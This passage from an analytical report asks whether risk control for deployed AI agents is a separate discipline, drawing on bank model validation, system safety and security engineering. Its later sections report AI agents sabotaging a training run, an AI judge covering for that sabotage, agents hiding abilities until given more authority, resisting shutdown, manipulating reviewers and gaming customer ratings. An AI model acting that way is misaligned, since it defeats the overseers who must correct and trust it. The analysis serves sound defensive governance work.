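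Since then, governments have mostly dealt with parts of the field separately. The American government's NICE framework, issued as a standard reference in 2017, listed 52 security roles and the knowledge each required. In 2022, Singapore began to license companies that sell penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) or security monitoring. The UK Cyber Security Council received a royal charter in 2022 and has awarded chartered titles since 2023, beginning with specialists in secure system design and in governance and risk management. The titles are voluntary, so employers can still hire people without them.

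It is difficult to tell whether any of this has reduced harm. The number of reported breaches depends on how many attackers there are, what they want and whether the law requires victims to report. A company that hires chartered staff may also report more breaches because those staff find more of them. A fair comparison would need similar companies facing similar attacks, and neither the Council's criteria nor the British titles provide that.

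### How banks check their models

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much their investments could lose in a day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, had issued guidance on validating such models by 2000. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, extended that guidance to cover everything from a model's development to its daily use. The regulators cited wider use of models in more complex products, new capital rules and recent supervisory experience. They also acknowledged that many banks might already follow much of the guidance, so here too the methods came first.

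The central principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. If the person reviewing the refund agent gets a bonus only if it launches by Friday, she has little incentive to find faults. If she doesn't know that a slow payment system can cause double payments, she lacks competence. If she finds the fault but the sales director launches anyway, she lacks influence.

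Influence can come from formal authority, standing in the company or support from senior managers. OpenAI's proposed risk analyst, who was to have no direct authority, would therefore have depended on the other two. The regulators also suggested looking for cases in which a reviewer's work had changed a model or its use. That test would be easy to apply at the retailer. If the reviewer has examined 20 changes to the agent and none has led to a correction, a restriction or a delay, the review is a formality unless the developers are exceptionally careful.

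Under the guidance, validators were generally supposed to have neither built nor used the model and to have no stake in the result. Finding every fault was not left to users, because they are less likely to question an error that benefits them. But independence was "not an end in itself", and developers could do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically.

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first is the department that runs an activity, which is responsible for its risks. The second is a separate risk team, often including the model validators, that sets limits and challenges the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. At the retailer, customer service would answer for the refund agent, a risk team could refuse a higher refund limit, and an auditor would check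 whether that team had ever refused one. A small retailer may not have enough people for all three.

This separation doesn't guarantee good results. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model in one of its investment offices, which roughly halved the reported risk. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's model reviewers were separate from that office, but JPMorgan's own investigation found that they had hurried their approval under pressure from it and may have overlooked operational flaws as a result. The office lost more than $6 billion that year, mainly because of its trading positions. This one failure doesn't show that validation is useless across thousands of models.

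### What bank regulators expect now

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, sufficient independence, and standing to effect change |
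| Validators | Generally people who neither build nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Force | A supervisory expectation | No supervisory criticism for departing from it |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded as new and rapidly changing |

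Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling, but they give no figures on whether the old regime reduced losses. The change therefore doesn't show that independent validation failed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

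Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October American regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on agents, who approved the agents' actions and how staff could shut the agents down. The report relies on unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents under the title *Super Intelligence* (SI), the American government's new term for AI. Examiners are to look for ways agents add to existing risks, such as credit or operational risk, and "should not treat SI as a separate and distinct risk category". Uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits and more independent validation. The OCC suggests, for example, that a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model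 that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC has long experience with independent model checks, so its refusal to create a separate category is meaningful evidence against a self-contained discipline for agents. But that decision concerns how banks classify risks, and a bank could still employ agent specialists in its operational risk team. The framework's wording is also loose. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework describes what banks "may" or "could" do and sets no new expectations. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may adjust how independent their reviews are based on the consequences of each use and how quickly the system changes.

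According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank may treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This suggestion would help with agents in particular. For example, a retailer that followed it would record a fault if its refund agent correctly settled a complaint it had no authority to handle.

### System safety

System safety engineering developed after American missiles exploded in their silos. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has written much of the field's modern theory, recounts that in the 1950s the US Air Force left safety largely to the designers of each component. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests. In one accident, engineers had designed the counterweights of the silo's lift to raise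 a fuelled missile for launch, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower it again after a test.

The Air Force responded in 1962 with a specification requiring missile contractors to run a safety programme covering the whole system. In the same period, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the Minuteman missile. This method starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The title and some of the field's main methods therefore developed together. NASA set up its own programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. A general military standard followed in 1969, and its successors are still in use.

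Leveson's central idea, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), is that accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even if no component breaks. She often uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably sent a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs behaved as engineers knew they could, and the software met its written requirements.

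Leveson argues that engineers should first state the conditions the system must maintain, such as keeping the engines on until touchdown, and then work out who or what enforces each one, from the software up through managers to regulators. Every controller needs accurate information about what it controls and the power to act on it. The lander's software could control the engines, but its information about the lander's state was wrong. This approach has an obvious appeal for AI agents.

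The field doesn't require safety specialists to be independent of the builders, and practice has varied. After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003, investigators found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and lacked the power to challenge it. The investigators recommended a technical authority outside the programme.

The US Navy already had something similar in SUBSAFE, a safety programme it created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Leveson describes a separation of powers in which a programme manager may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has accepted, while a third group checks the evidence. SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in.

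According to Leveson, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then, it has lost no submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified. Submarine design, training and navigation also changed over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not account for all of the improvement. The record is still much better evidence of SUBSAFE's effect than a survey, because it covers more than 60 years and the loss of a submarine is hard to miss.

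### How the five cases compare

| Field | Did the methods come before the title? | Were the specialists independent of the builders? | Did outcomes improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE | Yes | Partly: separate teams that can return work to developers | Surveys suggest so, but do not establish the cause |
| Software engineering | No | No: a licence would have certified the builders themselves | No good evidence for licensing |
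| Cybersecurity | Mostly | Often, through separate teams and outside testers | No good evidence for professional titles |
| Bank model risk | Yes | Generally, under the 2011 guidance | No good evidence; separate reviewers failed at JPMorgan |
| System safety | They developed together | It varied: strongly in SUBSAFE, weakly at Columbia | A strong record for submarines, with other possible causes |

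SRE spread because employers found its methods useful and could hire people to apply them. The software engineering exam had official support, but few employers asked for it. A certificate for controlling agents could fail in the same way if it appeared before employers, insurers or courts had a use for it.

Independence seems to help most when the specialists can refuse a proposal. JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the investment office but yielded to it, whereas the Navy's technical authority can remove an unsafe option from the programme manager's list. The Navy also has a clearly defined accident to prevent. A retailer could copy this arrangement to prevent one serious harm, such as payments to anyone other than the original buyer, by requiring a named person outside the agent's team to approve any change that could make such a payment possible. That person would have much less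 to check than someone responsible for every mistake the agent might make.

These five cases can't show how often a separate discipline is the right answer, because they are all fields that people still recognise. In the 1990s, many companies employed a webmaster to design the website, write its code and look after the server. The work grew enormously, but most companies eventually divided it among designers, developers and administrators.

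## What are the strongest arguments against a separate discipline?

Critics of a separate discipline expect existing engineers to absorb agent risk control as the work grows, as happened with the webmaster's job. The six main objections differ widely in how much they weaken the claims that agent risk control has its own body of knowledge, is a distinct role, and is a distinct profession.

### Ordinary engineering under a new name

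The bluntest objection comes from *AI Safety Is Just Security Engineering With Extra Steps*, a 2023 essay by a security engineer who once worked in NATO cyber defence. It argues that the model is new but the discipline is not. The essay lists four threats: confidently wrong answers, prompt injection, leaked data, and uneven performance across languages or groups of users. It answers each with something engineers already do, and says teams should write down what the system must never do, restrict its access, layer defences and keep records.

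This is right about most of the work, but the essay's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection is misleading. The essay recommends separating users' text from the system's instructions, which works for databases but not reliably for language models. A good security engineer who relied on the comparison could wrongly think the problem was solved. The essay's other advice, to limit tool access and treat every input as hostile, would still reduce the damage.

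DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, raises the same objection to his own paper, asking whether he is only renaming the safety practices of ordinary supercomputing. He grants that the objection "has force". Most of the seven controls he recommends, such as narrow permissions, a test environment and a second approver, are familiar. The least familiar is an "uncertainty gate", which stops the agent from acting when the context or authorisation is ambiguous. At the retailer, the gate would stop a refund if two orders matched the same email.

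In DeBardeleben's view, the change is in the reason for having the controls. Suppose a scientist or an agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. Loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check might make it finish but hide the evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist tempted to do this knows it could damage her career, but an agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people around it, usually afterwards. He calls this "accountability asymmetry".

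One argument is that the law already deals with harm done by machines. Nobody tries to punish an autopilot, because its maker and operator are liable. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but points out that liability determines who pays after a failure, and something still has to stop the action beforehand. He therefore has one process propose an action, a critic examine the evidence behind it, a gate hold sensitive actions for approval, and an executor with limited access carry them out. An auditor later looks for patterns across many decisions. For the refund agent, the critic should read the delivery record rather than the agent's summary, or it may repeat the agent's mistake.

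This is ordinary separation of duties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, likewise advises organisations to extend such practices to agents instead of reinventing them. But it also describes some failures as "genuinely new", such as when agents that work together drift into a shorthand that people can't read. The report's industry consultations suggest this is mostly a future problem. As of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another, and customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks and strict limits.

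The other common reply is that the combination is new even if the parts are old. Telukunta and colleagues find that each of the four sciences they draw on largely does not address the problems the others do. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the combination is a fifth science. Electricians and plumbers working on the same house need a site manager to make sure the plumber doesn't drill through a cable, but that coordination doesn't require a new science.

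The renaming objection therefore seriously weakens the knowledge claim, though a modest amount of specialised knowledge remains. This includes how models mix instructions with data, how to tell whether two checks are independent, and how far to trust an old test result after a model update. The role claim is largely unaffected, because somebody still has to do the work even if it is familiar. The profession claim is weaker, because employers could rely on existing qualifications and add a short course.

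### Builders who stop worrying

Once a retailer has an agent-risk team, the people who write instructions for its refund agent may assume that the team will catch their mistakes. These writers know the agent best, so if they become less careful, the team may not catch enough mistakes to make up for it.

Some evidence suggests that people think this way. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports interviews with product managers about responsible AI, a broader subject that includes fairness and privacy. Some of them, usually at larger and more specialised organisations, did little because they believed other teams were dealing with it. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

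A second team could make things worse if its presence makes the builders less careful. Suppose the builders catch 90 of every 100 faults on their own, leaving 10. A review team that catches 60% of those would leave four. But if the builders relax and catch only 70, 30 faults reach the reviewers and 12 get through. With these numbers, if the builders catch fewer than 75, more faults get through than if there were no review team and the builders had stayed careful.

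However, people also neglect this work when no team exists. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a "many hands" problem, in which so many people share responsibility that nobody clearly has it. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), practitioners reported that most organisations had no structure to ensure accountability, so staff who were unsure of their roles could neglect the work without consequences. One practitioner suggested a dedicated operations role to continue assessments after deployment. Both sources predate today's agents, but the IBM developers described much the same confusion in 2026.

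How much builders relax probably depends on what the specialists take over. There are three common arrangements.

| Arrangement | At the retailer | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | One team tests and approves every agent | Consistent standards and a clear record | Queues, and reviewers who don't know the business |
| Specialists in product teams | A risk engineer works with the people who build the refund agent | Fast decisions by someone who knows the agent | Duplicated work, and pressure on the specialist to approve a launch |
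| Small central group that sets standards | The group sets rules for payment limits, and the refund team applies them and answers for the results | Shared methods without a transfer of responsibility | Each side assumes the other is checking |

*AI Team Structures That Work* (2026) favours embedded engineers where products change quickly, more central control where regulation is strict, and tighter standards and stronger review where mistakes are expensive. Most of the experts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* want a central or cross-functional team for responsible AI. One of them, Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M Group, says that "someone needs to be in charge", though she might be expected to think so because she leads such work herself.

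The software company GitLab has chosen a version of the third arrangement. According to its *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, a central group is responsible for governance, security review and common standards, but not for how any department uses AI. A senior person in each department coordinates its AI work. The consultancy Mantel Group, however, calls such hybrids "the most insidious" option because companies usually drift into them without designing them. None of these sources compares failure rates under the three arrangements.

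The third arrangement still looks best for the retailer, provided that the builders stay responsible for the agent's failures and the central group can block a few dangerous changes. Google's site reliability engineers have a similar safeguard, since they can hand an unreliable service back to its developers.

This objection weakens the role claim only if specialists take over responsibility for safety, rather than setting standards and advising. It doesn't affect the knowledge claim, because builders who keep responsibility also need to know how agents fail. But a licence could make the problem worse if builders came to think that only licensed staff were responsible for safety.

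### A bank is not a hospital

Someone who has spent years controlling a refund agent may be little use in a hospital. The table compares three invented agents.

| | Retailer: issues refunds | Bank: freezes suspicious payments | Hospital: sorts patients' messages by urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costly mistake | It pays a fraudster | It freezes the deposit for a family's house | It leaves a message about a stroke until Monday |
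| Can staff undo it? | Sometimes | Usually, but perhaps too late | No |
| Safest response to doubt | Wait before paying | Unclear, because paying and freezing can both do harm | Treat the message as urgent |
| Who can spot the mistake? | A fraud investigator | A financial-crime specialist | A nurse |

Even switching the agent off affects the two organizations differently. The retailer's customers wait longer for their money, while the hospital could have a night's worth of unsorted messages and too few nurses to read them.

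Reid and colleagues accept that controls depend on the setting. They list possible controls for each failure, but say their report "does not prescribe specific controls". The organisation that deploys the agent has to choose, based on how likely and severe the harm is and what the control costs.

They do offer a common way to reason about the choice, which is the best reply to the objection. They start with a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely. In the hospital, patients sometimes describe serious symptoms casually, which can lead the agent to mark their messages as routine. A prevention control might send every mention of chest pain straight to a nurse, while a recovery control might have a nurse skim the routine pile every two hours. Assurance means checking that these controls work, perhaps by planting test messages. Prevention, recovery and assurance all depend on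 foundational controls, such as a reliable record of who wrote what and when. The same approach would help the bank, though the details would be different.

Some of the arithmetic carries over too. Suppose it costs $4 to have a person check one decision. If p is the chance that the agent is wrong and L is the cost of a mistake, checking is worthwhile when

p × L > $4

For a wrong refund of $60, that means checking when the chance of a mistake exceeds 6.7%. If a missed emergency costs $100,000, the hospital should check whenever the chance of missing one exceeds one in 25,000. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 75,000 trials without a missed emergency to show that the agent's risk was below that threshold. It could instead allow the agent to move messages up the queue but never down. A nurse could have suggested that rule without any formula, but the calculation shows why a few hundred successful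 tests would not justify letting the agent move messages down.

Some safety practitioners want people with safety skills in every organisation that deploys AI. They argue that safety depends on how a system and its surroundings interact, so the company that trained the model can't make it safe alone. Medicine divides the work similarly. Drug companies test a product before sale, but doctors and hospitals report side effects in patients whom the trials didn't include.

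This is a strong argument against leaving all the expertise in AI laboratories, but it also supports the knowledge claim, because it means many more people need to learn the same core skills. Scale makes this difficult in practice. A shop with ten employees won't hire an agent specialist, so it may have to buy an agent with strict default limits and give one person the authority to switch it off. A larger company could make someone in every department responsible for agents and train none of them properly.

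Some problems cross the boundaries between domains. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents that meet under rules agreed by several organisations, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The refund agent could end up in the third situation without the retailer choosing it, because customers are beginning to use their own agents. A customer's agent might rewrite a rejected complaint 50 times, which few people would have the patience to do.

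The retailer could limit the number of claims per account, but a single person can register many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents. Banks face the same problem, and expertise in refunds or loans doesn't solve it. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations need to cooperate to set up shared identity checks and ways to halt a failure spreading across several platforms.

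The domain objection weakens the profession claim most, at least if the profession has one exam for everyone. Standards for each industry seem more realistic. The objection also counts against a role in which specialists move freely between employers without learning the business. The knowledge claim still holds in a narrower form, in which people combine a common core with knowledge of their own domain.

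### Is this already system safety engineering?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson helped develop, is one of the main methods of system safety engineering. Analysts start with the losses people want to avoid and work out which actions could cause them. If this method works for AI agents, controlling their risks may already be part of system safety engineering.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an invented calendar agent that can read events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells her colleagues why. There is no attacker, and each tool works as it should.

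The engineers first identify who is affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Her colleagues value prompt notice, so a late email is also a loss. The engineers then look for actions that could cause these losses and write requirements to prevent them. Finally, they turn the requirements into exact rules for ordinary code to enforce. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who aren't entitled to them, and another requires one email to each attendee after every change. The code blocks some actions, requires others, allows some without asking, and holds the rest for the user to confirm.

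Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. A program searched every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found ways to leak private information when the rules were absent but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is a stronger result than a low failure rate in a few hundred trials, but it applies only to the model they checked. In practice, somebody has to label the appointment as private, and the tools' descriptions have to be accurate. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

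They also restrict the method to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. The retailer could write a rule against paying twice on the same order, but it would struggle to write one that identifies every undeserved refund. The retailer also can't use STPA to estimate how often the agent will make such a mistake, so it still needs to evaluate the agent.

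*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, a view it calls the "Engineering Conception". On this view, research counts as AI safety if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. This includes finding hazards, detecting unusual inputs and testing whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This view leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people, philosophical work on what it means to align a model, and proposals to license powerful models.

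They think this boundary is harmful because it affects which projects get money and which experts governments consult. They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. For similar reasons, they don't think AI companies should have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is weaker against the narrower idea that risk control for deployed agents belongs to system safety. The retailer doesn't need a theory of licensing to stop double payments. They also claim that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, but the calendar example suggests this is too strong. Their definition wouldn't establish a separate discipline in the sense used here either. Police officers, insurers and locksmiths all try to reduce burglary, but they don't form one discipline because their methods and training differ.

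Of the six objections, this one probably weakens the knowledge claim most. It makes agent risk control look like a specialism within system safety, with added knowledge of language models, attackers and statistical testing. It strengthens the role claim, since organisations with dangerous systems have often employed dedicated safety staff. But the case for a new profession is weaker, because an existing body of safety engineers could add the specialism to its own training.

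### Knowledge that expires

A textbook on agent failures might be out of date before students finished the course. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* acknowledges that researchers have not yet classified the ways agents fail and do not understand how training affects behaviour after deployment. The environments agents work in also change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a few other agents. Six months later, it may compete with dozens for the same reservations, and their strategies may have adapted.

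A method that works well now can stop working. Reid and colleagues consider monitoring a model's written reasoning the best available way to detect deception, but training a model to perform better can make that reasoning harder to read. They note that Anthropic discusses this tendency in its published safety account of its Fable 5 model.

The success rate of a particular attack may be obsolete when the next model arrives, but some knowledge lasts much longer, such as separation of duties and the statistics of testing. People who control agents therefore need to learn how to measure a new model more than they need to memorise facts about the current one. Rapid change is a bigger problem for the claim that controlling agents is a profession than for the claim that it is a discipline, because an examining body would have to keep rewriting its questions.

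Another argument is that better models and automated monitoring will soon make the specialists unnecessary. Newer models do resist attacks better and break fewer rules, but companies may respond by giving them more authority. Suppose the refund agent makes a $60 mistake on 1% of 10,000 monthly requests, which costs the retailer $6,000. A new model cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, and the retailer raises the payment limit so far that the average mistake costs $600. The monthly loss is still $6,000, but it now comes from ten mistakes instead of 100, and a random audit of 300 requests has a 74% chance of missing them all. With the old limit, the loss would have fallen by 90%, so whether better models reduce losses depends partly on how much authority companies give them.

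The evidence on automated oversight is thin. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study of a reliability tool, says that how well AI agents perform continuous reliability work has not yet been rigorously quantified. This is more credible coming from people who want such tools to succeed, although it also helps justify their study.

Automated reviewers may also fail in the same way as the agents they review. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. The simulations don't show how often such failures would happen in practice.

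*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, which normally takes a lot of skilled labour. Because a bad safety analysis could itself cause harm, the developers also applied STPA to the tool. This produced 21 principles for the analysis it writes and eight for the software around it, each tied to a specific point in the code. The paper still lists an on-call engineer among the tool's controllers. Automation of this kind could let one engineer supervise many more agents, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the automated analysis.

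The evidence here does not show that controlling the risks of deployed agents will always need people. If automated checks became reliable and companies kept agents' permissions narrow, a retailer might need an outside specialist for only a few days a year. It is therefore safer to claim that this will be a distinct role for the next few years than to predict a permanent occupation. An elaborate licensing system would be a poor investment while the role's future is so uncertain.

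### An agent with the wrong aims

Operational controls work best against random mistakes. Suppose the retailer has limited card refunds but forgotten that the agent can also issue gift vouchers. An agent that makes random mistakes will rarely issue one wrongly. A second agent, which has learned in training to seek high customer ratings, may discover that vouchers raise them and issue vouchers every day. The retailer could learn little about the second agent from a year of clean records with the first, but might relax its controls because of them.

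The more worrying possibility is an agent that behaves well until it has more authority. Reid and colleagues explain that one example proves an agent can do something, but no set of tests can prove it lacks an ability it has reason to hide. They make this point about other organisations' agents, but it would apply equally to a company's own agent if its aims differed from the company's. Good test results and a well-run operations team could then make the company overconfident.

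Researchers use "alignment" to mean making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend. DeBardeleben separates this from accountability, which concerns what happens when the model behaves badly, and thinks a deployment needs both. A well-aligned refund agent can still apply last year's policy by mistake, and a modest model with narrow access and independent review may be safer than a better one with direct access and few records.

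He also considers whether agents could have something to lose, as employees do. An agent that wanted to protect its own future might respond to penalties, but it might also hide its faults or resist being switched off. For now, he prefers external controls. He concedes that a capable enough system might learn to manipulate its reviewers, so these controls reduce risk but don't prove that the agent is trustworthy.

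Hard limits such as the daily refund cap are the best operational answer because they hold whatever the agent's aims are. But they only work if someone has anticipated the harm and the agent can't change the limit. Those conditions are realistic for an agent that only handles refunds, but much harder to meet for a coding agent that can edit the company's systems. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

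This objection limits what the role can promise. A specialist can say that the refund agent has no known way to exceed its cap, but not that it has the right aims. A professional certificate would be dangerous if customers or managers treated it as evidence of both. The objection also lends some support to the claim that the discipline has its own body of knowledge, because recognising the wrong aims requires an understanding of training that reliability and security engineers usually lack. However, much of that knowledge comes from alignment research and depends on access to the model's training, which a retailer rarely has. The retailer can ask its supplier for evidence of how the model behaves under pressure, and keep the agent's permissions narrow if the supplier has little evidence to offer.
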